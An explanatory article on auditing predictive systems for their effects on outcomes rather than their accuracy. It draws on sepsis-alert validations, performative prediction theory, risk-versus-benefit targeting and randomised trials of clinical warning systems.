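# Auditing predictive systems for their effects on the world

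## What it means to audit a prediction for its effects

A predictive system is a model or program that estimates something unknown or still to come, together with the way people display and use that estimate. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who may deteriorate, schools to find pupils likely to drop out, lenders to price the risk of default, and courts to judge whether a defendant will return for trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions whose courts use risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial.

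Most checks on predictive systems are accuracy audits, which measure how well the predictions match what later happened. An audit of effects measures how outcomes differ because people used the predictions, compared with a stated alternative. More accurate predictions do not always have better effects. A very accurate alarm does nothing for patients whose doctors have already seen the problem, while a mediocre one may help if it brings a nurse to the bedside an hour sooner.

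### From a score to an outcome

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's own response to an infection. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are less likely to die of it, so hospitals want early warning of it. Hundreds of US hospitals get these warnings from the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems builds into its hospital record software.

The model uses data in the patient's electronic record to produce a score between 0 and 100, refreshed about every 15 minutes. The score prompts no action until someone sets a threshold that turns it into a label. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital set the alert at six or higher, within the range of five to eight that Epic recommended. When a score reaches the threshold, an alert appears.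 A nurse or doctor then examines the patient, orders cultures and antibiotics, or dismisses the alert. (In other systems, a machine makes this decision, as when a lender's software refuses every application below a cut-off.) The outcome, whether or not the patient recovers, comes only after the decision.

Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, write this chain in symbols. Data X yield a risk score R, the score yields an assessment Ŷ (the "high-risk" label), the assessment informs a decision D, and the decision affects the outcome Y. They add Z for the policy change an organisation makes when it introduces the system, since the organisation also decides which cases get a score, who sees it and what they may do in response. An accuracy audit compares R or Ŷ with Y, so it leaves out D and Z, through which the system affects outcomes.

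### Discrimination and calibration

Accuracy has more than one meaning. One is discrimination, which is how well a score ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not. Suppose two patients who later develop sepsis scored 80 and 30, and three who do not scored 50, 20 and 10. Pairing each septic patient with each of the others gives six pairs, and the septic patient has the higher score in all but one (30 against 50). The proportion, 5/6 or about 0.83, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

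Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk of sepsis, about ten of them should develop it. If thirty do, the model is poorly calibrated, however well it ranks patients. Calibration and ranking are largely independent. Dividing all of a well-calibrated model's probabilities by ten would ruin its calibration without changing the ranking, and so the AUC. A model that gives every patient the hospital's average rate is well calibrated, but its AUC is only 0.5. Neither calibration nor AUC measures what people did with the predictions.

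### What the Epic validations measured

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known accuracy audit of a hospital alert. It compared the model's scores with the diagnoses for 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of six, the model generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis.

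Epic disputed the threshold, saying in a statement in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher one, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. One of the researchers objected to Epic's definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he granted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but said it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he thought imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

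A later study of the same model by Kamran and colleagues shows how much measured accuracy can depend on which scores are counted. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. In about 85% of the sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria. Much of the model's apparent predictive accuracy therefore seems to have come from the clinicians' own orders, and an alert adds little information once a doctor already suspects sepsis.

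Epic released a second version in 2022, and the dispute over counting continued. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, computed two AUCs from the same 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The first, 0.86, came from giving each hospitalisation a single score, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest of the entire stay for everyone else. The second, 0.62, came from taking the highest score of the past two hours, at each hour of the stay, and checking whether sepsis followed in the next eight. The single-score method makes the model look better, partly because it discards the false alarms that septic patients set off outside the eight-hour window, and partly because patients without sepsis mostly go home within hours and have little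 time to set off any.

Even counting by hospitalisation, the more favourable method, implies many false alarms. Of every 1,000 hospitalisations in that study, about 33 involved sepsis. At a threshold of 25, the model flagged 62% of those, roughly 20, and 12.4% of the other 967, roughly 120, which makes six false alerts for each true one. Counted hour by hour, there were 24 false alerts for each true one. The results of the two methods do not always differ this much. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. They found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 by encounter and 0.75 to 0.86 by prediction over a four-hour horizon.

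None of these figures shows whether any patient fared better. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the model ran silently and clinicians never saw its scores, so it had no effect on the patients, whether one prefers 0.86 or 0.62. The four health systems did show the alerts to staff, but Wong and colleagues state that they did not design their 2026 study to evaluate outcomes such as mortality. The 2021 study comes closest to measuring a benefit, because it reports that the model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics. An alert could have helped these patients, but how many it would have helped depends on what the staff would have done on seeing it.

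### The outcome that nobody sees

To say that an alert helped a patient is to compare the patient's outcome with the alert to the outcome the same patient would have had without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes and write them Y(1) and Y(0). The effect on the patient is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect over a population is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average. We can observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient. A patient who got the alert and survived might have survived without it, and no amount of record-keeping can recover the missing outcome.

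Four invented patients show what can go wrong. Count survival as 1 and death as 0.

| Patient | Alert? | Y(1), with alert | Y(0), without | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 0 | Survived |
| B | Yes | 0 | 0 | Died |
| C | No | 1 | 1 | Survived |
| D | No | 1 | 1 | Survived |

Both columns together show that alerts save A and change nothing for the rest, an average effect of +0.25. An analyst with the hospital's records sees only the last column, where half of the patients with an alert survived and all of those without one did. The alert looks deadly because the model flagged the sicker patients, as it should.

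An auditor can estimate the average effect of an alert, though not its effect on an individual, because E[Y(1) − Y(0)] equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], and each of these averages can be estimated from a different group of people. The groups have to be alike in everything but the alert. Random assignment makes them alike, apart from chance differences. In ordinary use of a threshold, everyone above it gets the alert and nobody below it does, which leaves no similar patients to compare. Raji and colleagues point out that a change of policy can supply the missing variation in who gets the alert, for example when a hospital switches the system on at a known date or shows the scores to some staff and not others.

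Auditors should also specify which effect they are measuring. The effect of antibiotics on sepsis may be large and the effect of the alert tiny. Suppose an alert flags 100 septic patients, 90 of whom the staff would have treated promptly anyway. Of the other ten, the staff treat five promptly because of the alert and ignore it for the rest. If prompt treatment raises survival by 20 percentage points, the alert saves one of the 100 patients. Auditors can find the weakness by measuring the alert's effect on decisions separately from the decisions' effect on patients. If clinicians ignore the alert, the hospital has to change how it presents the alert. If they act on it and patients do no better, the hospital needs to examine the treatment.

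### The comparison case

Y(0) stands for the outcome that would have occurred without the system, when some other practice would usually have been in place. An effect has no definite meaning unless that alternative is stated. Suppose 10% of septic patients die with an alert in place, 12% under unaided clinical judgement and 9% under a simple checklist. The alert then lowers mortality by two percentage points compared with unaided judgement but raises it by one point compared with the checklist.

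In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, Johnson and Zhang (2022) use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for the method that an algorithm would replace in a public agency, such as the way a housing agency chooses among applicants when it has too few vouchers. In US social policy this method is mostly a list of priority categories such as age, income and disability; in bail hearings it is the judge's discretion. Johnson and Zhang argue that researchers have neglected the drawbacks of choosing by category. To show that an algorithm does harm or good, a critic who lists its errors or a vendor who cites its high AUC must compare those results with the old method's. An audit could also compare the algorithm with other changes to the programme, since Liu and colleagues note that building or buying a model uses staff and money that might have gone to those changes.

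The comparison case can change without anyone mentioning it. At the four health systems that ran version 2 of the Epic model, version 1 had been triggering alerts until the day of the switch. Comparing deaths before and after the switch would therefore give the effect of replacing one alert with another, which might be small even if having alerts at all greatly helped or harmed patients. The intervention being tested needs to be specified just as carefully. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of a sepsis warning. They compared standard care with an on-screen flag plus a notice to the pharmacist, so their result is for the flag and the notice combined.

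### Three routes from output to world

The sepsis alert illustrates how a prediction can affect outcomes through the decision about the person scored. Raji and colleagues treat this as the only route, since in their view a predictive system can affect outcomes only by influencing decisions. Within an institution that seems right, at least if every response by staff counts as a decision.

A model's outputs also affect the data that later models learn from. A hospital's records of this year's patients become the training material for next year's model, and this year's alerts have already affected those records. If an alert prompts antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the record pairs a high score with a good outcome, and a model trained on it may rank the next such patient as safe. The opposite distortion is also possible. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues identified sepsis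 partly by orders for cultures and antibiotics, and they concede that alerts may have inflated the model's measured accuracy by prompting some of those orders. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which is some reassurance. The gap in the data is more obvious in the courts, where records never show whether a jailed defendant would have failed to appear if released.

The remaining way a prediction can affect an outcome is by changing what people believe. A published forecast that a bank will fail can send depositors to withdraw their money, and a price forecast moves the price if enough traders act on it. In these cases the outcome shifts because thousands of people revise their expectations, rather than because an official uses a score to make a decision about someone. Sometimes it shifts towards the forecast, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling. Liu and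 colleagues leave online platforms and social media outside their framework, which concerns institutions with few decision-makers and many subjects. Auditing a public forecast needs a different unit of study, since there may be no individual cases to compare.

### Audits, monitoring and impact assessments

An audit examines a system against a stated question and standard, over a definite period, and ends in a finding that others can dispute. An audit of effects needs evidence from actual use, whether in a trial or in ordinary service. People use the word "audit" loosely, but audits differ from routine monitoring and impact assessments. The people who run a system monitor it continuously. A hospital, for example, counts alerts per shift, watches for missing laboratory values and checks whether the AUC is drifting. Monitoring can show that something has changed without showing why. An impact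 assessment, written before deployment, sets out who might gain or lose and what safeguards the organisation plans. It is itself a forecast, and Raji and colleagues hold that nobody can evaluate the consequences of a predictive system beforehand by examining its formal properties alone.

Many exercises called audits measure accuracy rather than effects. The "fairness audit" in the 2026 Epic study, for example, compared scores and AUCs across groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity, which checked whether the model predicted equally well for each. A hospital can learn something about a model's effects from a bad enough accuracy result, but much less from a good one. A score that ranks patients no better than chance before treatment begins is unlikely to lead staff to the patients they have overlooked. Narayanan (2026) therefore probably overstates the case in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is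 a Category Error?* by saying that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

An audit of effects also needs linked records of the score, the decision and the outcome for each case, which many organisations do not keep together. According to Raji and colleagues, New York City publishes extensive information on the evaluation of its pretrial risk tool but does not show how release decisions change with the score or the recommendation. Outsiders can use this information to check how well the tool predicts, but not whether it changed any judge's decisions.

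## Why an accurate prediction can still do harm

Some predictive systems do harm in a way that raises their measured accuracy, so an accuracy audit is not a fair substitute for an audit of effects. An invented example with 200 cancer patients shows how this can happen.

### Better ranking, more deaths

A hospital gives radiotherapy to every patient with late-stage cancer. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 are alive six months later, and only 10 would have been alive without the treatment. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 80 are alive. Researchers train a model on these records, and it correctly predicts a 40% chance of six-month survival for the fast-growing group and 80% for the slow-growing group. Because radiotherapy has harsh side effects, the hospital then reserves it for patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 50%. The next 200 patients have the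 same mix of tumours.

| | Fast-growing: survive | Fast-growing: die | Slow-growing: survive | Slow-growing: die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat everyone | 40 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Doctors treat only slow-growing tumours | 10 | 90 | 80 | 20 |

Under the new policy, thirty more patients die, but the AUC rises. As in the sepsis example, we calculate the AUC by pairing each survivor with each patient who died, and we count ties as half. Under the old policy, 120 survivors and 80 deaths make 9,600 pairs. The survivor has the higher score in 80 × 60 = 4,800 of them, and in another 4,000 both patients have the same type of tumour and so the same score. The AUC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or about 0.71. Under the new policy, 90 survivors and 110 deaths make 9,900 pairs. The survivor has the higher score in 80 × 90 = 7,200 of them, and 2,500 are ties. The AUC is (7,200 + 1,250) / 9,900, or about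 0.85.

The ranking improves because withdrawing treatment widened the gap between the two groups. An analyst who monitored only the AUC would report that the model was working better than before.

The example adapts a hypothetical case from *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025). In the original, radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, so the hospital ends up treating exactly the wrong patients. Doctors do use prognoses in this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook, on the expectation that treating them would be futile. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a starker possibility, in which a clinical team withdraws life-saving treatment because a patient's predicted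 risk of death is high, and the patient then dies. The prediction would count as correct even if treatment could have prevented the death.

### Which models are harmful in this way

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when an accurate prediction does harm in a simplified setting. Patients fall into two groups according to a single feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted value exceeds a threshold. They call a model harmful if either group does worse than before, and "self-fulfilling" if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it.

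Since the old policy was uniform, the new one changes treatment for only one of the two groups. A rise in the AUC means that the gap between them has widened, so either the group with better prospects has improved or the group with worse prospects has deteriorated. The old policy settles which. If doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only patients with good prospects, the other patients are the only ones whose care has changed, and a higher AUC means that they are doing worse. The same reasoning covers every combination in which outcomes change at all:

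| Old policy | New policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with good prospects | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients with good prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The bottom row is the closest to a medical warning system. If a warning leads to treatment that works, high-risk patients' outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients, and the AUC falls. A hospital that dropped the model because its AUC fell would lose something useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect could help explain results like the low AUC that Wong and colleagues found for the Epic Sepsis Model in 2021. It might, but a weak model would also have a low AUC, and we can't tell from the AUC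 alone which explanation is right.

An auditor cannot tell from data collected after deployment whether a model has done harm or good without also knowing the old policy. Suppose the hospital in the tumour example had previously treated no one, and 60 of the 100 patients with slow-growing tumours would have survived untreated. Treating that group now saves 20 lives, and the AUC rises from 0.77 to 0.85. The hospital ends up with the same 90 survivors and the same AUC as in the original example, where the new policy caused 30 more deaths.

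Good accuracy on past data does not prevent harm. When a model guides treatment, a policy based on it harms a group if it removes a treatment that was helping or adds one that hurts. The model's AUC on historical records does not indicate whether the policy will do either. If the treatment helps everyone at least a little and doctors give it only to patients with good prospects, the AUC cannot fall, so monitoring it for a decline will not reveal the harm.

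To check that the result did not depend on extreme numbers, van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated outcomes over a range of moderate treatment effects. They found harmful self-fulfilling models there too, some with a rise in AUC of more than 0.1. These calculations do not show how many models in use are harmful. Real doctors seldom treat everyone or no one, and real models use many features, which the proofs do not cover. The researchers recommend the table only for judging a model after a hospital has introduced it without a proper evaluation.

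### What a drift in calibration reveals

Unlike the AUC, calibration registers the harm in the tumour example. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, and after the change of policy only 10% survived. For a model that was calibrated on the old records, the drift in each group x is

drift(x) = [π_new(x) − π_old(x)] × [E[Y(1)|x] − E[Y(0)|x]],

where π is 1 if doctors treat the group and 0 if they do not, and the second bracket is the effect of treatment on survival. For fast-growing tumours this is (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.10) = −0.30. For slow-growing tumours the first bracket is zero, and so is the drift. The gap between predicted and observed survival equals the effect of the new policy, provided that nothing else has changed.

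It follows that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if, in every group, either doctors treat patients as they did before or the treatment doesn't affect the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This is slightly overstated, because the theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts. If radiotherapy doesn't improve survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, a model that predicts survival can still help by leading doctors to withhold it, which spares those patients the side effects.

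The theorem also depends on all patients with the same score being of the same kind. Suppose a model predicts a 40% chance of survival for each of 100 patients, and doctors stop treating all of them. Survival falls to 20% in one half and rises to 60% in the other half, whom the treatment was harming. Forty patients still survive, so the model is still calibrated, even though the policy has killed some patients and saved others.

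Drift also does not prove that the model had an effect. Sicker patients, a new drug or a change in how staff record deaths could each cause it. But drift is at least a reason to investigate, and its direction is easier to interpret than a change in the AUC. If fewer patients survive than predicted, they are doing worse than similar patients did when researchers collected the training data.

### How retraining hides the effect

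Organisations commonly respond to drift by retraining the model on recent data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) observe in *Performative Prediction* that people who ignore how predictions influence outcomes see the effect as an unwanted shift in the data, and retrain to keep up with it.

In the tumour example, the retrained model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 10% chance of survival. It is well calibrated and has an AUC of 0.85. Doctors who see the 10% have even less reason to treat, and the 30 extra deaths no longer show up as an error. An auditor with only the current model and records would find accurate predictions and a policy of withholding treatment from patients who appear to have almost no hope. The auditor would need the old model's predictions, or records from the years when doctors treated everyone, to discover that 40% of these patients used to survive. Hospitals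 that overwrite old versions of a model, or keep only recent scores, therefore destroy evidence about its effects.

When acting on a prediction makes it false, retraining may never produce a stable model. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of models that predict which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital, so that staff can offer them follow-up care. Suppose a group of patients has a 30% risk of readmission without follow-up and 10% with it, and the hospital offers follow-up to anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. The first model predicts 30%, so the patients get follow-up and 10% are readmitted. A model trained on those records predicts 10%, so the hospital stops the follow-up and readmissions rise back to 30%. The next model predicts 30% again and the hospital restores the follow-up, so each model fits its training data but is wrong about the patients it is used for.

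Raji and colleagues describe a way to escape this cycle by predicting the outcome separately under each possible decision, E[Y(1)|X] and E[Y(0)|X]. Such a model would give the hospital both the 30% and the 10%. Its predictions would also be more likely to stay accurate if the policy changed, since neither figure depends on how often staff currently offer follow-up.

### Stable models and optimal models

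Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D, which the model has no power to alter. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that results when an organisation deploys a model with parameters θ. They measure the model's error, or loss ℓ, on the data that its own use produces, and call the average the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

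A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that results from its own use. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that results from using the first model, in which case retraining on that data returns the same model.

The biased coin example in "Performative Prediction" can be recast as lending to show how an accurate prediction can still do harm. Half of a bank's applicants have a poor credit history (X = +1) and half a good one (X = −1). The model predicts a default rate of ½ + θX, and the true rate is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the effect of credit history by itself, and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. The prediction affects defaults because applicants with worse scores pay higher interest, which makes it harder for them to repay. Take μ = 0.2 and ε =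 0.2. If the bank starts with θ = 0.2 and keeps retraining, θ moves to 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At this stable point the model correctly predicts that 75% of applicants with a poor history will default.

The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third. That model is miscalibrated, predicting a default rate of 83% in the same group when the actual rate is 77%. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated scores push outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways a model can reduce its performative risk: learning, which fits the data as they are, and steering, which shifts the data towards something easier to predict.

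"Optimal" here means best by the loss function, which need not reflect the interests of the people concerned. Suppose the hospital in the tumour example treats every patient whose predicted survival is above 30%. Two models are then stable. One predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the doctors treat them and 40% survive. The other predicts 10%, so the doctors do not treat them and 10% survive. For this group the average squared error is 0.24 with the first model and 0.09 with the second, because an outcome that happens 10% of the time is easier to predict than one that happens 40% of the time. The second model is therefore performatively optimal, even though 30 more of every 100 such patients die under it. A designer could avoid this by including survival itself in the loss function instead of rewarding only accuracy.

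Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data at such a point never contradict the model. Current data are enough to check for stability but generally not for optimality, which depends on what would happen under models that nobody has deployed.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model close to the optimal one if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and small changes to the model make only small changes to the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal when these conditions don't hold. Decision thresholds violate the condition on small changes, because moving a patient's predicted risk from 19% to 21% can trigger follow-up.

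The framework also gives auditors no baseline without a model. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) note in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that it compares deployed models only with one another, so it cannot define the effect of introducing a model in the first place. They add that retraining a stable model has an effect close to zero. An audit comparing this year's version with last year's might therefore find no difference, even if the first version had transformed the hospital's treatment policy.

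### Accurate predictions that are not worth having

Long before machine learning, economists debated whether anyone could accurately predict events that respond to predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast could allow for its own influence. Suppose that publishing a forecast p, between 0 and 1, leads to an outcome R(p) in the same range. If R is continuous, then R(p) = p for at least one p, and that forecast comes true after publication.

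In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) extends this answer in two ways. He drops the requirement of continuity, so the result also covers decisions based on a threshold, and he gives an efficient method for finding the forecasts. The forecaster issues a prediction rule, observes the outcomes, and chooses the next rule so that past errors tend to cancel out, both overall and within the groups the forecaster has specified. The final predictor picks one of these rules at random for each new case. Its remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. The proof assumes that predictions affect people's outcomes but not their recorded features, so it does not cover applicants who rearrange their finances to get a better score.

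"Accurate" in this result means calibrated, and a calibrated forecast can be nearly worthless. Perdomo constructs an event whose probability is p + 0.01 when the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when p is higher, so no single forecast equals the event's probability. A forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a number slightly above it is calibrated, because the event happens about half the time. But these forecasts do not distinguish the cases in which the event happens from those in which it doesn't, and their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this setting. Always forecasting 0 would keep the event's probability at 1% and the error at only 0.01.

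Perdomo calls such calibrated predictions "often undesirable", but he proves only that they can be, using one constructed example. He also objects to them because they predict poorly, which is different from causing harm. It is more useful for auditors to know that outcomes under a calibrated forecaster look the same as they would if the forecasts had no influence. Good calibration after deployment is therefore not enough to show that a system had no effect on the world. This is consistent with the theorem of van Amsterdam and colleagues, which also requires calibration on data from before deployment.

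### Targeting by risk and by benefit

Many predictive systems exist to ration scarce resources, such as tutoring, nursing time or housing. They usually rank people by E[Y(0)|X], their expected outcome without help, and prioritize those at highest risk. The alternative is to rank people by E[Y(1) − Y(0)|X], the expected difference that help would make. Raji and colleagues illustrate the first approach with the VI-SPDAT, a tool that US homelessness services use to score how vulnerable people are. Many jurisdictions adopted it after a federal mandate to have some formal system for setting priorities.

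The two rankings can differ greatly. Suppose a city has 200 homeless households and can give intensive support to 100. Y is 1 if a household is homeless again within two years.

| Group | Homeless again without support | Homeless again with support | Effect of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 high-risk households | 70 | 65 | −5 |
| 100 moderate-risk households | 40 | 15 | −25 |

With no support, 110 households would be homeless again. If the city gives the places to the high-risk group, the number falls to 105 (65 + 40). If it gives them to the moderate-risk group, the number falls to 85 (70 + 15). A lottery would lead to 95 on average, so using an accurate risk score to give places to the high-risk group does worse here than chance, and making the score more accurate would not help.

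A city may still have good reasons to target by risk. It may think it owes most to the people in the worst position, even if the same money would do more good elsewhere. Risk is also easier to estimate than the effect of support. The rankings may disagree because intensive support barely helps the high-risk households, in which case Raji and colleagues would have the city consider stronger help as well as a different order of priority.

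Risk is sometimes a good guide to benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of cholesterol-lowering drugs, which can be expected to help patients at high risk of cardiovascular disease more than those at low risk. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks at every level of risk, it lowers a 20% risk to 15% and a 4% risk to 3%. Ranking patients by risk then also ranks them by benefit, so a more accurate risk score directs the drug to the people it helps most. But a score's accuracy does not show whether benefit grows with risk in a particular case.

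### When better prediction is enough

Some decisions require only a prediction because the effect of acting is already known. Raji and colleagues use an example from Kleinberg and colleagues (2015), in which someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain. The person already knows that an umbrella will keep them dry and that carrying one won't affect the weather.

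Together, these two facts let anyone work out the value of a forecast from old records. Suppose carrying an umbrella causes 1 unit of annoyance, getting wet causes 5, and it rained on 30 of the past 100 days. Always carrying an umbrella would have caused 100 units of annoyance, and never carrying one would have caused 150. Following a forecast that caught 24 of the rainy days and gave 14 false alarms would have caused 38 units from carrying and 30 from getting wet, a total of 68. Following a perfect forecast would have caused 30. Nobody needs an experiment to establish this, and any forecast that misses fewer rainy days without adding false alarms is worth more.

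For some institutional decisions, an audit can focus mainly on accuracy. When a hospital forecasts tomorrow's emergency arrivals to plan its staffing, the forecast does not change how many people fall ill overnight, and managers know roughly how serious the consequences of an understaffed shift are. Checking that the forecast is accurate and that managers use it would cover most of what matters.

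Whether a decision is an umbrella problem depends on which outcomes count. Bail looks like one if the only concern is whether defendants turn up in court, since a defendant in jail cannot abscond. But Raji and colleagues point to a body of research on how pretrial detention affects the later course of defendants' cases and lives. A court that considers these effects has to estimate them separately, because a more accurate forecast of missed court dates does not measure what detention does to defendants.

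## Randomised trials of systems in use

A court can measure how a risk score affects defendants by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees it. Apart from chance differences, the cases with and without the score are then alike in everything else, including factors missing from the records. The judge still makes every decision, so the court can run the trial without letting a program decide anyone's liberty. The trial estimates the effect of making the score available, E[Y | shown] − E[Y | hidden], where Y is the defendant's outcome. This estimate includes cases where the score was available but the judge never looked at it.

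Trials can also check accuracy more cleanly than ordinary use, because staff cannot act on a score that the software hides from them. AONL's *AI tool shows promise in predicting deteriorating patient condition*, a news item from an association of nurse leaders, reports that one hospital score stayed accurate through the pandemic in a randomised trial of more than 10,400 patient visits. That accuracy does not show whether patients did better when staff could see the score.

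### What to randomise

Trials that randomise individual cases need the fewest patients. VUMC's *AI predicts blood clot risk in hospitalized children* (2023) describes a trial at Vanderbilt's children's hospital that randomly divided patients into two groups across 17,000 hospitalisations and gave the treating teams a blood-clot risk score for only one group. But the same doctors may treat both groups. If they learn from the scores that recent surgery matters more than they had thought, they will watch their other patients more closely too, and the trial will underestimate the score's effect.

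Randomising doctors or judges keeps what they learn from the score from affecting the comparison cases, unless they discuss it with colleagues. But there are far fewer doctors than patients, and they differ a good deal. With ten judges split into two groups of five, one unusually harsh judge can produce a difference that looks like an effect of the score. Wards are also few and different from one another, and patients move between them. Randomising whole hospitals or counties best limits the score's influence on comparison cases, but a trial can seldom recruit many.

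Researchers can learn more from a few sites by using a stepped-wedge design, in which every site starts without the system and switches to it on a randomly chosen date. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind. Each site serves as its own comparison, and none is permanently denied the system. However, more sites have the system late in the trial than early, so the effects of a bad flu season near the end can be mistaken for effects of the system unless the analysis accounts for them. When a forecast reaches a whole community at once, as in the trial of monsoon forecasts for farmers, the village is about the smallest sensible unit to randomise.

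*Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial on a single cardiology floor with 85 beds. The protocol groups the rooms into 14 clusters and randomises the clusters again every two months, either to display patients' risk scores or not. Over the 20 months, this should even out differences between one end of the floor and the other, though a patient who is there when the clusters are randomised again may change arms.

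### Two alerts tested on deaths

CONCERN is a warning system that estimates hospital patients' risk of deterioration from how closely nurses monitor them. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives the example of a nurse who checks a patient's vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires a check only every six. The model detects such patterns in the record and shows a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name, updated hourly.

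Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 hospital units in two US health systems. Half the units showed the CONCERN icon and half gave usual care. The trial ran for a year at each system and covered 60,893 hospital stays, 33,024 with the icon and 27,869 without.

| First event of the stay | Icon shown | Usual care | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
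|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532 to 0.778) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861 to 0.993) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093 to 1.426) |

A hazard ratio compares two groups by how fast an event occurs among patients who have not yet had it, so a ratio of 0.644 means the rate of death was 35.6% lower. The interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. In absolute terms, NEJM Clinician reports mortality of 0.55% compared with 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Rossetti and colleagues say stays were 11.2% shorter, but their ratio of 0.914 implies 8.6%, as do their average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours. They found no significant difference in cardiac arrests or in readmissions within 30 days.

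A one-third fall in deaths is a large effect for a coloured icon, and the way outcomes were counted could exaggerate it. Rossetti and colleagues counted only the first bad event of each stay, so a patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there a week later was counted as a transfer, not a death. Transfers rose in the icon group, so some of its deaths may have gone uncounted, but these are unlikely to explain the whole difference. At usual-care rates, the icon group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 unplanned transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. Even if all 58 extra patients later died, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain.

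The analysis also excluded patients who had do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care orders before any of the outcomes occurred. A red icon might prompt the conversation that leads to such an order. If it did, the icon caused some of the patients most likely to die to be excluded from the icon group's count. Counting every death in each arm, without excluding anyone for events after admission, would settle both doubts.

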